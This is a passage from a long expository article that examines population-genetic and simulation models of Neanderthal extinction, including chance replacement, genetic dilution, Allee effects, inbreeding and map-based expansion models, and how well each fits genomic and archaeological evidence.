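Shultz and colleagues reject pure chance because it would require bands to last only four years, which is too short to raise a child to adulthood. If bands lasted 20 years, replacement by chance would take 50,000 years. The same standard also rules out a fitness of 0.51, even though modern humans then win 88% of the time, because a small advantage largely determines who wins but does not make replacement much faster. Even a fitness of 0.55 barely meets the standard, and it does not meet it if the replacement took 5,000 years.

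Replacement is so slow in these results largely because all the bands are in a single line, so the two populations meet at only one place. Kolodny and Feldman also tested a version in which bands compete only with their neighbours, but with Europe divided into ten parallel lines. With 100 bands, each line has ten territories, and replacement took a median of 28 changes per territory. For replacement to finish in 10,000 years, a band could last about 360 years. With 500 bands, each line has 50 territories, and the median was 694 changes, or 14 years per band. A line five times as long takes about 25 times as many changes per territory because the time a randomly moving border needs to cover a distance grows with the square of that distance.

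A line of 50 Neanderthal territories therefore produces implausibly short-lived bands in both models. The McGill result of 2,500 band lifetimes is higher than Kolodny and Feldman's 694 partly because only the McGill model lets the border move into Africa. Ten shorter lines give a reasonable result, but Kolodny and Feldman chose that number "somewhat arbitrarily". Nobody knows how many separate routes across Europe would best represent the real spread, so these calculations cannot rule out chance, but they do show that replacement by chance would require a small population and many points of contact.

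In the version with neighbours, most bands live among their own kind, so a band of one species replaces a band of the other in only about 12% of the changes with 100 bands and 2% with 500. The median number of these replacements per territory is between 3.5 and 14.5, though many runs have fewer than two. If chance decided the outcome, at least some caves should contain alternating layers from the two populations. Neves and Serva cite the archaeologist Ofer Bar-Yosef, who compared the occupation of the Middle East with a long football game because the occupants of caves there changed several times. In most of Europe, such alternation is rare or disputed.

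### Whether unequal migration is a hidden advantage

Shultz and colleagues also question whether Kolodny and Feldman's model is neutral. They describe one-way migration and unequal migration rates as "undeclared proxies for a fitness advantage". If modern humans could settle in Neanderthal territory but Neanderthals could not settle in Africa, there must be a reason for the difference. An impassable barrier cannot be the reason, because modern humans later moved from Eurasia back into the Horn of Africa, about 30,000 years ago.

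In the McGill model, Neanderthals are free to enter Africa, and without a modern human advantage they often do. According to the random-walk formula, in a third of the runs that start with 50 bands on each side and end in a modern human victory, Neanderthals take over at least half of the modern humans' original territory before losing. With a modern human fitness of 0.55, this happens in fewer than 1% of such runs. Archaeologists have found no Neanderthal fossils or tools in Africa, which counts strongly against a contest between equals in which both groups could move freely.

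This objection counts less strongly against Kolodny and Feldman, whose model requires only a barrier to Neanderthals entering Africa. Neanderthals might have been poorly suited to African heat and diseases but equal to modern humans in Europe, where the replacement happened. As Shultz and colleagues say, that would still be an advantage for modern humans, but it would explain the one-way migration while applying only in Africa.

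The objection to unequal numbers is weaker. Shultz and colleagues find it hard to see a 7:3 majority as anything but another sign of fitness, since fitness means producing more descendants. But a species can also be more numerous because it has more land. If Africa had twice as much habitable land as Ice Age Europe, it could hold twice as many bands with no difference between the species. Shultz and colleagues accept that this is possible in theory but see no evidence for it.

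Shultz and colleagues add that modern humans replaced three populations (Neanderthals, Denisovans and archaic Africans), which would happen only one time in eight if each contest were a coin toss. This is evidence against chance if the populations were equal in size. But if modern humans had a 92% chance each time because they were more numerous, they would win all three contests 78% of the time.

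Kolodny and Feldman allow that one species may have been fitter, but argue that chance dominates when the advantage is small compared with 1/N, where N is the number of competing individuals. In a local encounter between a few hundred people, chance might mask an advantage of up to 1%. They also suggest that Neanderthals would probably have disappeared even if they had the advantage, unless it was very large. With one-way migration, they would eventually disappear despite an advantage, but the wait grows quickly as the advantage increases. If Neanderthals won 51 of every 100 contests instead of 50, the chance that a newly settled band's descendants would take over 100 territories would fall from 1 in 100 to about 1 in 1,300. If they won 55, it would be about 1 in 2 billion.

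The two sides therefore differ less about the mathematics than about which explanation needs more support. A neutral model requires no evidence of superior hunting or fertility, though philosophers dispute whether that makes it the natural default. It does require few bands, rapid turnover and a barrier to migration in one direction. *Interbreeding conditions for explaining Neandertal DNA in living humans* (2011), a companion to the model by Neves and Serva, shows that extinction times fall within a fairly narrow range when one group has a 10% fitness advantage. Without an advantage, extinction times vary widely and either group may die out. A single replacement is too little evidence to tell whether an advantage or chance produced it.

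### Disappearance by dilution

In all these models of competing bands, Neanderthals disappear when their last band dies out. They could also have disappeared while their descendants lived on, if enough modern humans joined their groups. *A simple analytical model for Neanderthal disappearance due to genetic dilution* (Amadei, Lin and Fattorini, 2025) calculates how long this would take if the two populations were equally fit.

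The model follows an average Neanderthal tribe of constant size. In each cycle, newly arrived modern humans take the place of a fraction χ of its breeding adults. Everyone then mates at random for at least 50 years, about twice the time an adult spends in the breeding population, before the next group arrives. After j cycles, the share of Neanderthal DNA is:

q = (1 − χ)ʲ

If two of every 30 breeding adults are newcomers in each cycle, the Neanderthal genetic share falls to 50% after ten cycles, 10% after 33 and 0.5% after 77. Amadei and colleagues treat 0.5% as disappearance, because 99% of people then carry two modern human copies at any given place in the genome. They calculate that reaching this point takes 10,000 to 30,000 years if newcomers arrive every 50 to 150 years and make up between 0.8% and 8% of the breeding adults each time.

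The result is certain because the supply of modern humans never runs out and no Neanderthal genes flow back into it. Amadei and colleagues justify these assumptions by estimating that modern humans were 10 to 100 times as numerous as Neanderthals. Their model therefore gives neither group an advantage in fitness but gives modern humans an overwhelming advantage in numbers. They describe it as a conservative baseline because selection against Neanderthal genes would speed up replacement. Selection in favour of genes that suited the European climate would slow it down.

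Estimates of how long the two populations coexisted in Europe vary widely. Many reach 10,000 to 15,000 years, which would be long enough for the faster versions of this process. But the University of Geneva's *The encounter between Neanderthals and Sapiens as told by their genomes* puts the coexistence at only "a few millennia", and the regional dates also point to shorter overlaps. Amadei and colleagues justify periods of up to 30,000 years by including the Middle East and much earlier contacts, some more than 200,000 years ago. But early contacts weren't part of a continuous process if long periods without migration separated them.

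A short overlap would not rule out dilution, though, because a modest increase in migration would speed it up enough. If newcomers arrived every 100 years and made up 10% of the breeding adults each time, slightly above the range that Amadei and colleagues used, dilution would take 5,000 years. That inflow averages about 2.6% per generation, and a steady inflow at that rate would have nearly the same effect as the growth advantage of 3.5% per generation.

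The DNA of late Neanderthals is a greater problem for the model. An average tribe would have only 7% Neanderthal DNA halfway through the process, yet the late Neanderthals that Bossoms Mesa and colleagues compared show no recent modern human ancestry. Amadei and colleagues acknowledge that the Vindija Neanderthal has only about 2% modern human ancestry, less than the far older Altai woman. They suggest that the late individuals we still recognise as Neanderthals came from rare, isolated groups that had not mixed with modern humans.

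This is possible, since researchers would classify someone with 7% Neanderthal DNA as a modern human. But the average Neanderthal share takes about a sixth of the whole process to fall from 70% to 30%, or at least 1,600 years on their timescale. If dilution was the main cause, remains of people with intermediate ancestry from that stage should be fairly common across Europe. Instead, the genomes described so far fall into two distinct groups, with the early modern human from Peștera cu Oase among the most mixed.

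The Neanderthal DNA in living people also points to a shorter period of mixing. Science Media Centre Spain's *Genomic analysis clarifies the chronology of Neanderthal-modern human admixture* (2024) attributes most of this DNA to a single period that probably lasted about 7,000 years. A long series of separate arrivals across Europe should have left DNA from mixing at many different dates, unless the groups that absorbed the last Neanderthals have few living descendants.

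Arrivals from outside do not always replace the local gene pool. *Early Homo sapiens expanded into Europe 300,000 years ago* (Seddon, 2026) describes a proposal by the geneticist David Reich that early modern humans spread into Europe about 300,000 years ago and interbred with the people already there. In that case, the newcomers were diluted, and the population that became the later Neanderthals kept only 3% to 7% *Homo sapiens* ancestry. If Reich is right, the direction of dilution depended on how many newcomers kept arriving relative to the number of people they joined, a ratio that the model by Amadei and colleagues assumes.

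## Models in which small populations die out by themselves

In the models of competing bands, Neanderthals disappear because modern humans take their territories, but a small population can also die out without a rival. In *Inbreeding, Allee effects and stochasticity*, Vaesen, Scherjon and colleagues (2019) asked whether this could have happened to Neanderthals even if they had been identical to modern humans in ability and social life. Their models leave out modern humans and include only three dangers: inbreeding, a shortage of partners and helpers, and bad luck in births and deaths.

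### Why small numbers are dangerous

Most people carry a few harmful gene variants that have little effect in a single copy but can kill a child who inherits two. Relatives often carry the same variants, so a couple who are related are more likely to have a child with two copies. Geneticists call the resulting loss of survival or fertility inbreeding depression. They measure it in lethal equivalents. One lethal equivalent is either a single variant that always kills a person with two copies or several milder variants that together cause as many deaths. Estimates for modern humans range from 0.58 to 2.2 per person, or up to 3.2 if they include deaths before birth.

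If two half-siblings have a child, each harmful variant that their shared parent carried in one copy has a 1 in 16 chance of reaching the child in two copies. Inbreeding would kill about 4% of such children at 0.58 lethal equivalents per person, and about 20% at 3.2. In a small group that takes in no outsiders, everyone eventually becomes related, so people can't avoid inbreeding by choosing partners more carefully.

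An Allee effect is a fall in reproduction or survival when a population becomes small or sparse. In the logistic equation, a shrinking population recovers because each survivor has more food and space. With a strong Allee effect, the survivors do worse, so the population shrinks faster the smaller it gets. Neanderthals in a thinly populated region might have struggled to find partners. They might also have had too few people to hunt large animals, keep scavengers away from a carcass or help look after children.

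The remaining danger is chance variation in births and deaths, which ecologists call demographic stochasticity. If each person has a 3% chance of dying in a given year, a group of 50 loses 1.5 people a year on average, typically varying by 1.2 people, or 2.4% of the group. For a population of 5,000, the typical variation is 0.24%. A small group can therefore shrink for years even if its average birth rate exceeds its average death rate. It may also have a run of sons and too few daughters to replace their mothers.

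### A population with modern human birth and death rates

Vaesen and colleagues built two models. One is a Leslie matrix, the same kind of age-by-age table that Degioanni and colleagues used. The other is a simulation in VORTEX, a program that conservation biologists use to estimate the extinction risk of endangered animals. VORTEX tracks every individual and randomly determines each year who breeds, who dies and the sex of each newborn.

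Both models used birth rates from recent hunter-gatherers and death rates from a standard life table that closely matches their mortality. Without any of the three dangers, the population grew by 0.80% a year in the matrix model and by 0.76% in VORTEX, which includes the effects of chance.

The team then used VORTEX to simulate populations of 50, 100, 500, 1,000 and 5,000 people for up to 10,000 years, with ten runs per setting. They strengthened inbreeding depression or the Allee effect until at least one of the ten runs ended in extinction, and then until all ten did.

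Inbreeding alone was a minor threat. Within the range of 0.58 to 3.2 lethal equivalents, only populations that started with 50 people died out. Even if the Neanderthals had lived in 100 isolated bands of 50, each band would have had only about a one in ten chance of dying out. Vaesen and colleagues considered it an extraordinary assumption that every band did. If the bands' fates were independent, the chance of all 100 dying out would be 1 in 10¹⁰⁰.

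### The Allee equation

The Allee effect was far more dangerous. In the model, the share of women who give birth in a given year is:

E = p₀ × N/(N + A)

Here N is the population size and p₀ is the share of women who would give birth each year if population size didn't limit births. The team set p₀ at 0.33, or one birth every three years. A, the strength of the Allee effect, is the population size at which the share falls to half of p₀. In a population of 1,000, all ten runs ended in extinction once A reached 301. At that value, the share of women giving birth is 0.33 × 1,000/1,301, or about 0.25, so births come roughly every four years instead of every three. The table shows how the same value of A affects other population sizes.

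| Population | Women giving birth each year | Average time between births |
|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 31% | 3.2 years |
| 1,000 | 25% | 3.9 years |
| 500 | 21% | 4.9 years |
| 100 | 8% | 12 years |

The matrix model predicts that a population of 70,000 will go extinct once the time between births reaches 3.84 years. Putting that interval into the equation gives an estimated threshold of about 3.7 times A, below which deaths exceed births. With A at 301, the threshold is about 1,100 people, so a population of 1,000 is already shrinking, and its birth rate falls further as it shrinks.

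With A at 200, the threshold is only about 750, so a population of 1,000 would normally grow. Yet at least one of the ten runs at this setting ended in extinction. Chance fluctuations can push the population below the threshold, after which the Allee effect is likely to drive it to extinction.

Adding inbreeding at its highest value, 3.2 lethal equivalents, made smaller populations more likely to die out but had no effect on populations of 500 or more. Vaesen and colleagues concluded that Allee effects were probably a key factor in the Neanderthals' disappearance, and perhaps enough to cause it on their own, and that inbreeding occasionally sped up the loss of a local group.

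### How strong the Allee effect would have to be

Nobody has measured A for Neanderthals or modern humans. Vaesen and colleagues tested its plausibility indirectly, by noting that the birth intervals that led to extinction in the model are common among recent hunter-gatherers, whose averages range from 2.3 to 5.4 years. But these groups may have long intervals for reasons unrelated to small numbers, such as prolonged breastfeeding. A four-year interval leads to extinction in the model only because of the death rates used with it, and a real group with the same interval can maintain itself if more of its children survive. The comparison therefore shows that women can have births four years apart, but not that a population of 1,000 would cause them to.

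The required strength also rises with the size of the population. If A is 301, women in a population of 5,000 give birth every 3.2 years, and the population keeps growing. A would have to be over 1,300 for 5,000 people to decline, and about 18,700 for 70,000 people. At an A of 18,700, the birth rate would have halved while 18,700 Neanderthals were still alive. That is hard to believe if they were in contact with each other, since finding a partner or a hunting companion depends on how many people are within reach, not on the total for a continent. As 5,000 is about the lowest published estimate of the number of living Neanderthals, the result for 1,000 people applies to them only if they were already divided into isolated populations.

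The modelled population also declines easily because it grows so slowly to begin with. A fall of about a fifth in the birth rate stops growth of 0.8% a year. If an uncrowded population could grow by 2% a year, as in the earlier examples of competition, the Allee effect would have to be roughly three times as strong to cause a decline. But Vaesen and colleagues applied the effect only to births. If small groups also lost more infants because they had fewer helpers, a weaker effect on births would have been enough to cause a decline.

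Ten runs per setting give only a rough estimate of extinction risk. A setting with a true risk of 10% would produce no extinctions in ten runs about 35% of the time. Ten extinctions out of ten are compatible with a true risk as low as about 74%. More runs would estimate the risk for each value of A more precisely, but they would not show which value is right for Neanderthals.

### Harmful mutations

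Vaesen and colleagues assumed that Neanderthals carried no more harmful variants than modern humans do. Kelley Harris and Rasmus Nielsen argued in *The Genetic Cost of Neanderthal Introgression* (2016) that Neanderthals carried many more, and estimated that they were at least 40% less fit than modern humans on average.

This handicap differs from inbreeding depression, which mainly affects the children of relatives. The genetics blog Genes to Genomes explains that natural selection is less effective in small populations, where chance has more influence on which variants spread. As a rule of thumb, selection can hardly remove a mutation that lowers fitness by less than 1/(2N), where N is the effective population size. For an effective population of 3,000, that is about 1 in 6,000. Mutations this mild can spread through the whole population, and thousands of them may add up to a serious burden.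 The burden would also explain why living people have so little Neanderthal DNA in and around their genes, since selection would have removed the harmful variants after interbreeding.

The 40% figure comes from simulations, not from a count of harmful variants in Neanderthal genomes, and the total reduction in fitness depends heavily on how the variants' small effects combine. An independent study led by Ivan Juric, *The Strength of Selection against Neanderthal Introgression*, estimated that a child with one Neanderthal and one modern human parent might have carried about 7,000 harmful variants, each lowering fitness by 0.04%. If the effects multiply, the child's fitness would have been 94% lower than that of a modern human. Such children would have left few descendants, but people outside Africa still carry Neanderthal DNA, so the true reduction was probably smaller.

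Comparisons of actual genomes give less support for a large burden. *No evidence that natural selection has been less effective* (2014) found no clear evidence that Neanderthals carried more harmful mutations than people today. To test whether the burden had grown over time, Bossoms Mesa and colleagues compared early and late Neanderthals on three measures, including the ratio of mutations that change a protein to those that don't, and found no significant difference in any. This counts against a gradual genetic decline, but the comparison would not detect a burden that was already heavy 120,000 years ago.

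A constant burden cannot explain the extinction by itself, because Neanderthals had already lived with it for so long. But it could have left them less able to recover from losses, or put them at a disadvantage once they had competitors.

### The family at El Sidrón

The cave of El Sidrón in northern Spain contained the remains of 13 Neanderthals who lived about 49,000 years ago and, according to their DNA, were close relatives. In *Skeletal Anomalies in The Neandertal Family of El Sidrón (Spain)*, Ríos, Kivell and colleagues (2019) examined 1,674 bones and teeth from the site and identified 17 anomalies that they considered present from birth. The table compares some of them with their frequency in modern humans.

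| Anomaly | Modern humans | El Sidrón |
|---|---|---|
| Gap in the front of the top neck vertebra | about 0.1% | 2 of 13 |
| Gap in the back of the top neck vertebra | 0.7% to 3.8% | 2 of 13 |
| Lower milk canine kept into later life | up to 1.8% | 2 of 13 |
| Extra portion on a wrist bone | 0.5% to 3.1% | 3 of 13 |

The top neck vertebra provides the clearest evidence. Only five from the site were complete enough to check, but four of them had a gap. An earlier paper on the same bones, *Possible Further Evidence of Low Genetic Diversity in the El Sidrón*, reported that studies of other Neanderthal neck vertebrae had found no such gaps.

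This is good evidence of inbreeding, or at least of close kinship, but much weaker evidence of poor health. In living people, gaps in this vertebra usually cause no symptoms. Some of the other anomalies, such as a malformed foot, may have been more serious. Ríos and colleagues could not establish whether the family had a genetic disease. They thought harsh conditions during growth were unlikely to explain the anomalies, because the children seem to have grown normally. The frequencies are also hard to compare, because one inherited trait can appear in several skeletons from the same family.

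Ríos and colleagues suggested that the El Sidrón family might mark the start of the Neanderthals' demographic collapse, but one family is weak evidence for this. *An Enlarged Parietal Foramen in the Late Archaic Xujiayao 11 Neurocranium* lists rare skeletal abnormalities in several other ancient human populations, some of them more than a million years old, so such abnormalities are not a reliable sign of approaching extinction. The late Neanderthal woman from Goyet, who lived about 4,000 years after the El Sidrón family, showed no sign of recent inbreeding.

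### Why the Neanderthals lasted so long

Vaesen and colleagues accepted that Neanderthals had been few for about 400,000 years. They argued that Neanderthals did not die out much sooner because a population made up of many groups disappears only if all of them have bad luck, which is very rare but will happen given enough time. Their models left out year-to-year changes that affect everyone, such as drought or disease among prey. A good year can offset a run of bad luck in births and deaths, and a series of bad years can make it worse.

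These models explain how a small population can survive for a long time and then disappear, but not why the Neanderthals disappeared shortly after modern humans arrived. If the risk of extinction had been the same in every period of 10,000 years, a risk high enough to make extinction likely in any one period would probably have ended the Neanderthals long before modern humans came. Whatever the constant risk, the chance of surviving for 350,000 years and then dying out in the next 10,000 is at most about 1%, so something probably changed.

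Neanderthals had also recovered from an earlier decline. In *Archaeogenetic insights into the demographic history of Late Neanderthals*, Fotiadou, Pedersen and colleagues (2026) studied mitochondrial DNA from across Europe. They found that 20 of 22 late Neanderthals belonged to a single lineage, which began to diversify about 65,000 years ago. Archaeological sites from that cold period are concentrated in southern France. The team inferred that Neanderthals had retreated there and later spread out again, as far as the Caucasus.

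A strong Allee effect would have made this recovery difficult. However, people who retreat into a small area may still live close together, and so have less trouble finding partners than the same number scattered across Europe.

Fotiadou and colleagues also estimated that the effective population size fell rapidly from about 44,500 years ago and reached a minimum around 42,000 years ago. The estimate is based only on maternal lineages and does not identify the cause, but the estimated decline came when modern humans were already in Europe. Its timing may explain why the Goyet genome, from about 45,000 years ago, looks healthy. The geneticist Carles Lalueza-Fox, quoted in Smithsonian magazine's *Why Did Neanderthals Go Extinct?*, cautioned that these Neanderthals may have died out before genetic damage had time to show.

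### Modern humans as a barrier between groups

Vaesen and colleagues suggested that modern humans may have contributed to the extinction of Neanderthals without outcompeting them. By settling between Neanderthal groups, modern humans would have made it harder for Neanderthals to find partners elsewhere or move between groups. Each group would then have faced the dangers of a small population on its own.

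Under the Allee equation, isolating groups from one another could be enough to make a growing population decline. Suppose that A is 50, which makes the Allee effect much weaker than in the example above, and that 1,000 Neanderthals live in ten groups of 100. If the groups are in regular contact, N is 1,000, births come every 3.2 years and the population grows. If modern humans cut the groups off from one another, N is 100 for each group, births come every 4.5 years and all ten groups decline, although there are as many Neanderthals as before and they have lost no food to competitors.

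This is the most convincing version of the argument because it needs only a modest Allee effect and explains the timing. It still involves some competition, since modern humans who settle between two groups also use the land there. Climate could have had a similar effect. Ríos and colleagues cite an analysis in which the areas suitable for Neanderthals shrank and became less connected between 48,000 and 40,000 years ago, while those suitable for modern humans remained much better connected.

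The first modern humans in Europe were also few, so they faced the same dangers unless they kept in contact with other groups. Some evidence from Sunghir in Russia suggests that they did. The people buried there about 34,000 years ago were not close relatives, which geneticists have interpreted as a sign of wide social networks. But these people lived several thousand years after the Neanderthals disappeared.

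If modern humans isolated the last Neanderthals, genomes from after about 44,500 years ago should contain more long identical sections than the one from Goyet, even if harmful mutations had no time to build up. None of the five high-quality Neanderthal genomes that Bossoms Mesa and colleagues compared is clearly that recent.

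## Map-based simulations of the spread into Europe

Most of the models described so far have no real geography. Their populations share a single territory, form a row of bands or, in the culture-driven model, advance along a line. Real populations had to go round seas and mountains and live through cold phases that hit some regions harder than others. Map-based simulations include some of these conditions, so researchers can compare the results with the locations and dates of archaeological sites. Several of these simulations seem to show that competition with modern humans removed the Neanderthals, but the researchers had usually assumed that modern humans had a higher carrying capacity.

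### How a simulated map works

The map is a grid of square cells, typically 20 to 100 km across. Each cell has a carrying capacity for each population, which may be the same everywhere or depend on climate, vegetation or prey. The computer then repeats a few steps, once a year or once a generation:

- Each population grows towards its carrying capacity, usually by the logistic equation.
- Where both populations are present, they compete as in the Lotka–Volterra model. In some simulations they can also interbreed.
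- Some people move to neighbouring cells.

A population that enters new land in this way advances as a wave. The few people at the front multiply, and some of their descendants move on and do the same in the next cell. As in Flores's model, the speed of the front settles at about:

v = 2√(rD)

Here r is the growth rate at the front and D is people's mobility. Because of the square root, doubling the speed takes four times the growth rate or four times the mobility.

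For example, suppose cells are 50 km across and a quarter of the people move to a neighbouring cell in each generation of 25 years. In two dimensions, D is a quarter of the average squared distance moved per unit of time, which is 0.25 × 50²/4, or about 156 km² per generation and 6.25 km² per year. If the population can grow by 1.6% a year, it spreads at 2√(0.016 × 6.25), or about 0.63 km a year.

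That speed applies to empty land. Where Neanderthals have already filled the land and the two niches overlap completely, arriving modern humans grow at only r(1 − K₂/K₁), where K₁ is their carrying capacity and K₂ is that of Neanderthals. The table shows how this slows the front over the 3,000 km from the eastern Mediterranean to western Europe.

| Modern human advantage in carrying capacity | Speed of the front | Time to cover 3,000 km |
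|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.19 km a year | 15,700 years |
| 50% | 0.37 km a year | 8,200 years |
| 100% | 0.45 km a year | 6,700 years |
| 300% | 0.55 km a year | 5,500 years |
| No Neanderthals present | 0.63 km a year | 4,700 years |

With a 10% advantage, modern humans can replace Neanderthals within one valley in a few thousand years, but in a map-based simulation their front would take far too long to reach the Atlantic. Map simulations therefore tend to require a larger advantage than models of a single territory, unless they assume that people were more mobile.

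In the regional dates that Vidal-Cordasco and colleagues compiled, modern human tools appear on the lower Danube about 45,700 years ago and in northern Spain, roughly 2,400 km away, about 43,700 years ago. The front would therefore have moved at about 1.2 km a year, twice the example's speed on empty land. The dating errors are large, but the dates suggest that modern humans moved further or more often than the example assumes.

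### A wave with a fourfold advantage

The values in the example come from Currat and Excoffier's *Modern Humans Did Not Admix with Neanderthals during Their Range Expansion* (2004). The two population geneticists divided Europe, the Near East and North Africa into 7,500 cells and put Neanderthals in 3,500 of them. Each cell could support 10 Neanderthal women or 40 modern human women. With men and children included, the map could support about 140,000 Neanderthals and 880,000 modern humans. The modern humans started in a single cell near the present border between Saudi Arabia and Jordan.

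Currat and Excoffier chose the fourfold difference because they thought modern humans used local resources better. They then adjusted growth, movement and Neanderthal numbers until the spread took about 12,500 years, their estimate from the archaeology of the time. Both the modern human advantage and the duration of the replacement were inputs to the simulation.

They also tried other values. The table compares four of their scenarios, with speeds from the formula.

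| Growth per generation | Share of people who move | Modern human advantage | Speed from the formula | Simulated duration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 25% | 4 times | 0.55 km a year | about 12,500 years |
| 80% | 25% | 1.6 times | 0.55 km a year | about 12,500 years |
| 40% | 50% | 1.6 times | 0.55 km a year | about 12,500 years |
| 60% | 35% | 4 times | 0.79 km a year | about 8,000 years |

The simulated fronts move more slowly than the formula predicts, probably because there are few people at the front and they have to detour around seas. But the formula gets the relative speeds nearly right. Given the duration in the first row, it predicts 8,600 years for the last row.

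The first three rows have the same speed, although the advantage is 4 times in one and 1.6 times in the others, because faster growth or more movement exactly offsets the smaller advantage. If modern humans had both the fastest growth and the highest mobility in the table, an advantage of 1.23 times would give the same speed. We can therefore infer little about the size of the advantage from the duration of the spread unless we also know how fast people multiplied and how far they moved.

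The length of the overlap in each place is more informative. In the simulations, the two populations share a cell for 6 to 12 generations (150 to 300 years) in most scenarios with a fourfold advantage, and for 21 to 37 generations (roughly 500 to 900 years) with an advantage of 1.6 times. The overlap across a whole region would last longer, because the front takes perhaps another 1,000 years to cross 500 km. Even so, an overlap of 4,800 years on the lower Danube would be hard to reproduce with a fourfold advantage.

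The population sizes are also doubtful. The simulation has 64 modern humans per 1,000 km², while Schmidt and Zimmermann's archaeological estimate for the Aurignacian is about one.

### The failed prediction about interbreeding

Currat and Excoffier mainly wanted to estimate how often Neanderthals and modern humans had interbred. Tests of more than 4,000 living Europeans had found no Neanderthal mitochondrial DNA. In the simulation with a fourfold advantage, just one successful mating for every ten map cells over the whole period of overlap would have made 38% of today's European mitochondrial DNA Neanderthal.

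These few matings have a large effect because they happen at the front of the expansion. A child with a Neanderthal mother joins a small modern human group that is about to multiply, and the child's descendants multiply with it. Some of them settle the next cell, where more mixing follows, so the modern human share falls a little further with each step. Such matings could have left no trace today only if there were at most 34 to 120 of them in all of Europe, depending on the scenario. Currat and Excoffier concluded that Neanderthal women and modern human men were almost completely infertile together and that the two populations were probably separate species.

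Genomes later contradicted this prediction, as people outside sub-Saharan Africa carry about 2% Neanderthal DNA on average. The prediction failed because it relied only on mitochondrial DNA, which comes from the mother. Currat and Excoffier had acknowledged that they assumed no difference between the sexes in interbreeding, and that checking this would require nuclear DNA. If most mixed children had Neanderthal fathers, or if selection removed Neanderthal mitochondrial DNA, the rest of the genome could still carry Neanderthal ancestry.

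The simulation also predicted that, because modern humans spread in a wave, any Neanderthal ancestry would rise slightly with distance from the Near East. Ancient genomes now show such a gradient.

### What the gradient says about relative numbers

In *Tracing Neanderthal ancestry patterns through successive population expansions in Europe* (2026), Tsoupas, Quilodrán and colleagues, again including Currat, used this gradient to test a new version of the simulation. They analysed genomes from 102 hunter-gatherers who lived before farming reached Europe and from 613 early farmers. Neanderthal ancestry averaged 2.42% in the hunter-gatherers and 2.08% in the farmers, and in both groups it increased from south-east to north-west.

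The new map has 100 km cells and three populations, only two of which can be present at a time. Modern human hunter-gatherers first replace the Neanderthals, and farmers from Anatolia later replace the hunter-gatherers. The team used approximate Bayesian computation, running the simulation with many combinations of parameter values and keeping those that best reproduced the ancestry in the genomes.

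When hunter-gatherers entered Europe from the south-east, 90% of the simulations produced the observed gradient in Neanderthal ancestry, compared with only 3% when they started in Iberia. The farmers came the same way and acquired the gradient by mixing with the hunter-gatherers. They lowered the overall level of Neanderthal ancestry because they came from a region with less of it. In the best match, no Neanderthals lived north of about 55°N, roughly the latitude of Denmark's southern border.

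This simulation provided almost no information about how many modern humans there were for each Neanderthal. It fixed the effective population size of Neanderthals at 200 per cell and allowed that of the hunter-gatherers to be 2 to 10 times as large, with every ratio equally likely at the start. After comparison with the genomes, the 95% range for the ratio was 2.3 to 9.7, barely narrower than the 2.2 to 9.8 expected from the starting assumptions alone. Tsoupas and colleagues also tested the method on simulated data with known ratios and could not recover them reliably.

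The result is therefore not evidence that modern humans were at least twice as numerous, because the simulation did not include equal numbers. It also does not test any other modern human advantage. Both populations could grow equally fast, and Neanderthals were slightly more mobile, with 30% moving in each generation compared with 20% of modern human hunter-gatherers. Modern humans replaced Neanderthals because the simulation's inputs allowed the land to support more modern humans.

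The rate of interbreeding is much better supported. Tsoupas and colleagues estimated that between 0.4% and 0.8% of contacts led to fertile offspring, and their method recovered known rates well in tests. The rate may have been higher at first, since the simulation leaves out the first 10 to 20 generations after interbreeding, when selection removed much of the Neanderthal DNA. The simulation also cannot show whether biology or social custom kept the rate low.

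### Absorption through movement

The archaeologists Michael Barton and Julien Riel-Salvatore proposed that interbreeding itself made the Neanderthals disappear. *Modeling Human Ecodynamics and Biocultural Interactions in the Late Pleistocene* (Barton, Riel-Salvatore and colleagues, 2011) begins with how people moved around. Hunter-gatherers who often move camp carry few stones and keep resharpening them. Those who stay longer in a base camp and send out hunting parties can stockpile stone, so they leave more debris and a smaller share of resharpened pieces.

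The team used this contrast to track mobility in 167 stone-tool collections from 31 localities between Gibraltar and Jordan. People with base camps move camp less often, but their hunting parties cover much more ground over a year or a lifetime, so they are likely to meet more potential partners from other groups. A shift towards this way of life in the last ice age would have brought Neanderthals and modern humans into contact even without a migration across the continent.

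The simulation follows two populations and their mixed descendants. Users can vary the starting numbers, the distance over which people interact, and fitness, according to *Hominin ecodynamics v.1* in the CoMSES Computational Model Library. In further experiments, Barton and Riel-Salvatore (2012), in *Agents of Change*, found that the Neanderthals could disappear as a distinct population through mixing, even if they were no less fit than modern humans. *Neanderthal demise due to many influences, including cultural changes*, from ASU News, explains that this usually happens to the smaller population, and that Neanderthals were limited to western Eurasia. The explanation therefore assumes that modern humans were more numerous, but not that they were superior.

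If two populations mix completely, the share of Neanderthal DNA among their descendants equals the Neanderthal share of the people who mixed. Tsoupas and colleagues cite estimates that early modern humans in Eurasia had 6% to 10% Neanderthal ancestry before selection reduced it. Complete mixing would require 9 to 16 modern humans for each Neanderthal to produce that ancestry. That is possible if people kept arriving in Europe from a large population, but the genomes of late Neanderthals show no sign of it. Those genomes also count against the genetic dilution model.

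Barton and Riel-Salvatore also tested social barriers to mating, such as taboos, which changed the eventual outcome only if they were nearly 100% effective. But the later estimate from ancient genomes implies that more than 99% of contacts produced no fertile offspring. Although the two rates don't measure quite the same thing, mixing alone is unlikely to have absorbed the Neanderthals if the barrier was nearly that strong.

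### Maps of suitable land

To separate the effects of climate from those of competition, Banks, d'Errico and colleagues (2008), in *Neanderthal Extinction by Competitive Exclusion*, mapped where each population could have lived in three climate phases: a mostly mild one from 43,300 to 40,200 years ago, a severe cold one until 38,600, and a mild one until 36,500. They gave a computer program the locations of dated sites and a simulated climate for each phase. The program identified combinations of temperature, rainfall and terrain that the sites had in common, then marked all other areas with similar conditions.

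In the first two phases, the land suitable for Neanderthals and for modern humans overlapped broadly, except in southern Iberia. In the third, Neanderthal sites were confined to Mediterranean areas while modern humans spread. To find out whether climate was responsible, Banks and colleagues mapped where the conditions Neanderthals had lived in during the cold phase could be found in the following mild phase. This suitable area was much larger than the area Neanderthals still occupied, and the team concluded that competition had kept them out of the rest.

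The maps show suitable land without Neanderthals, and Banks and colleagues inferred competition from the simultaneous spread of modern humans. Their calculation did not include competition or assume that modern humans were superior. Disease, inbreeding or a shortage of partners could also explain the Neanderthals' absence.

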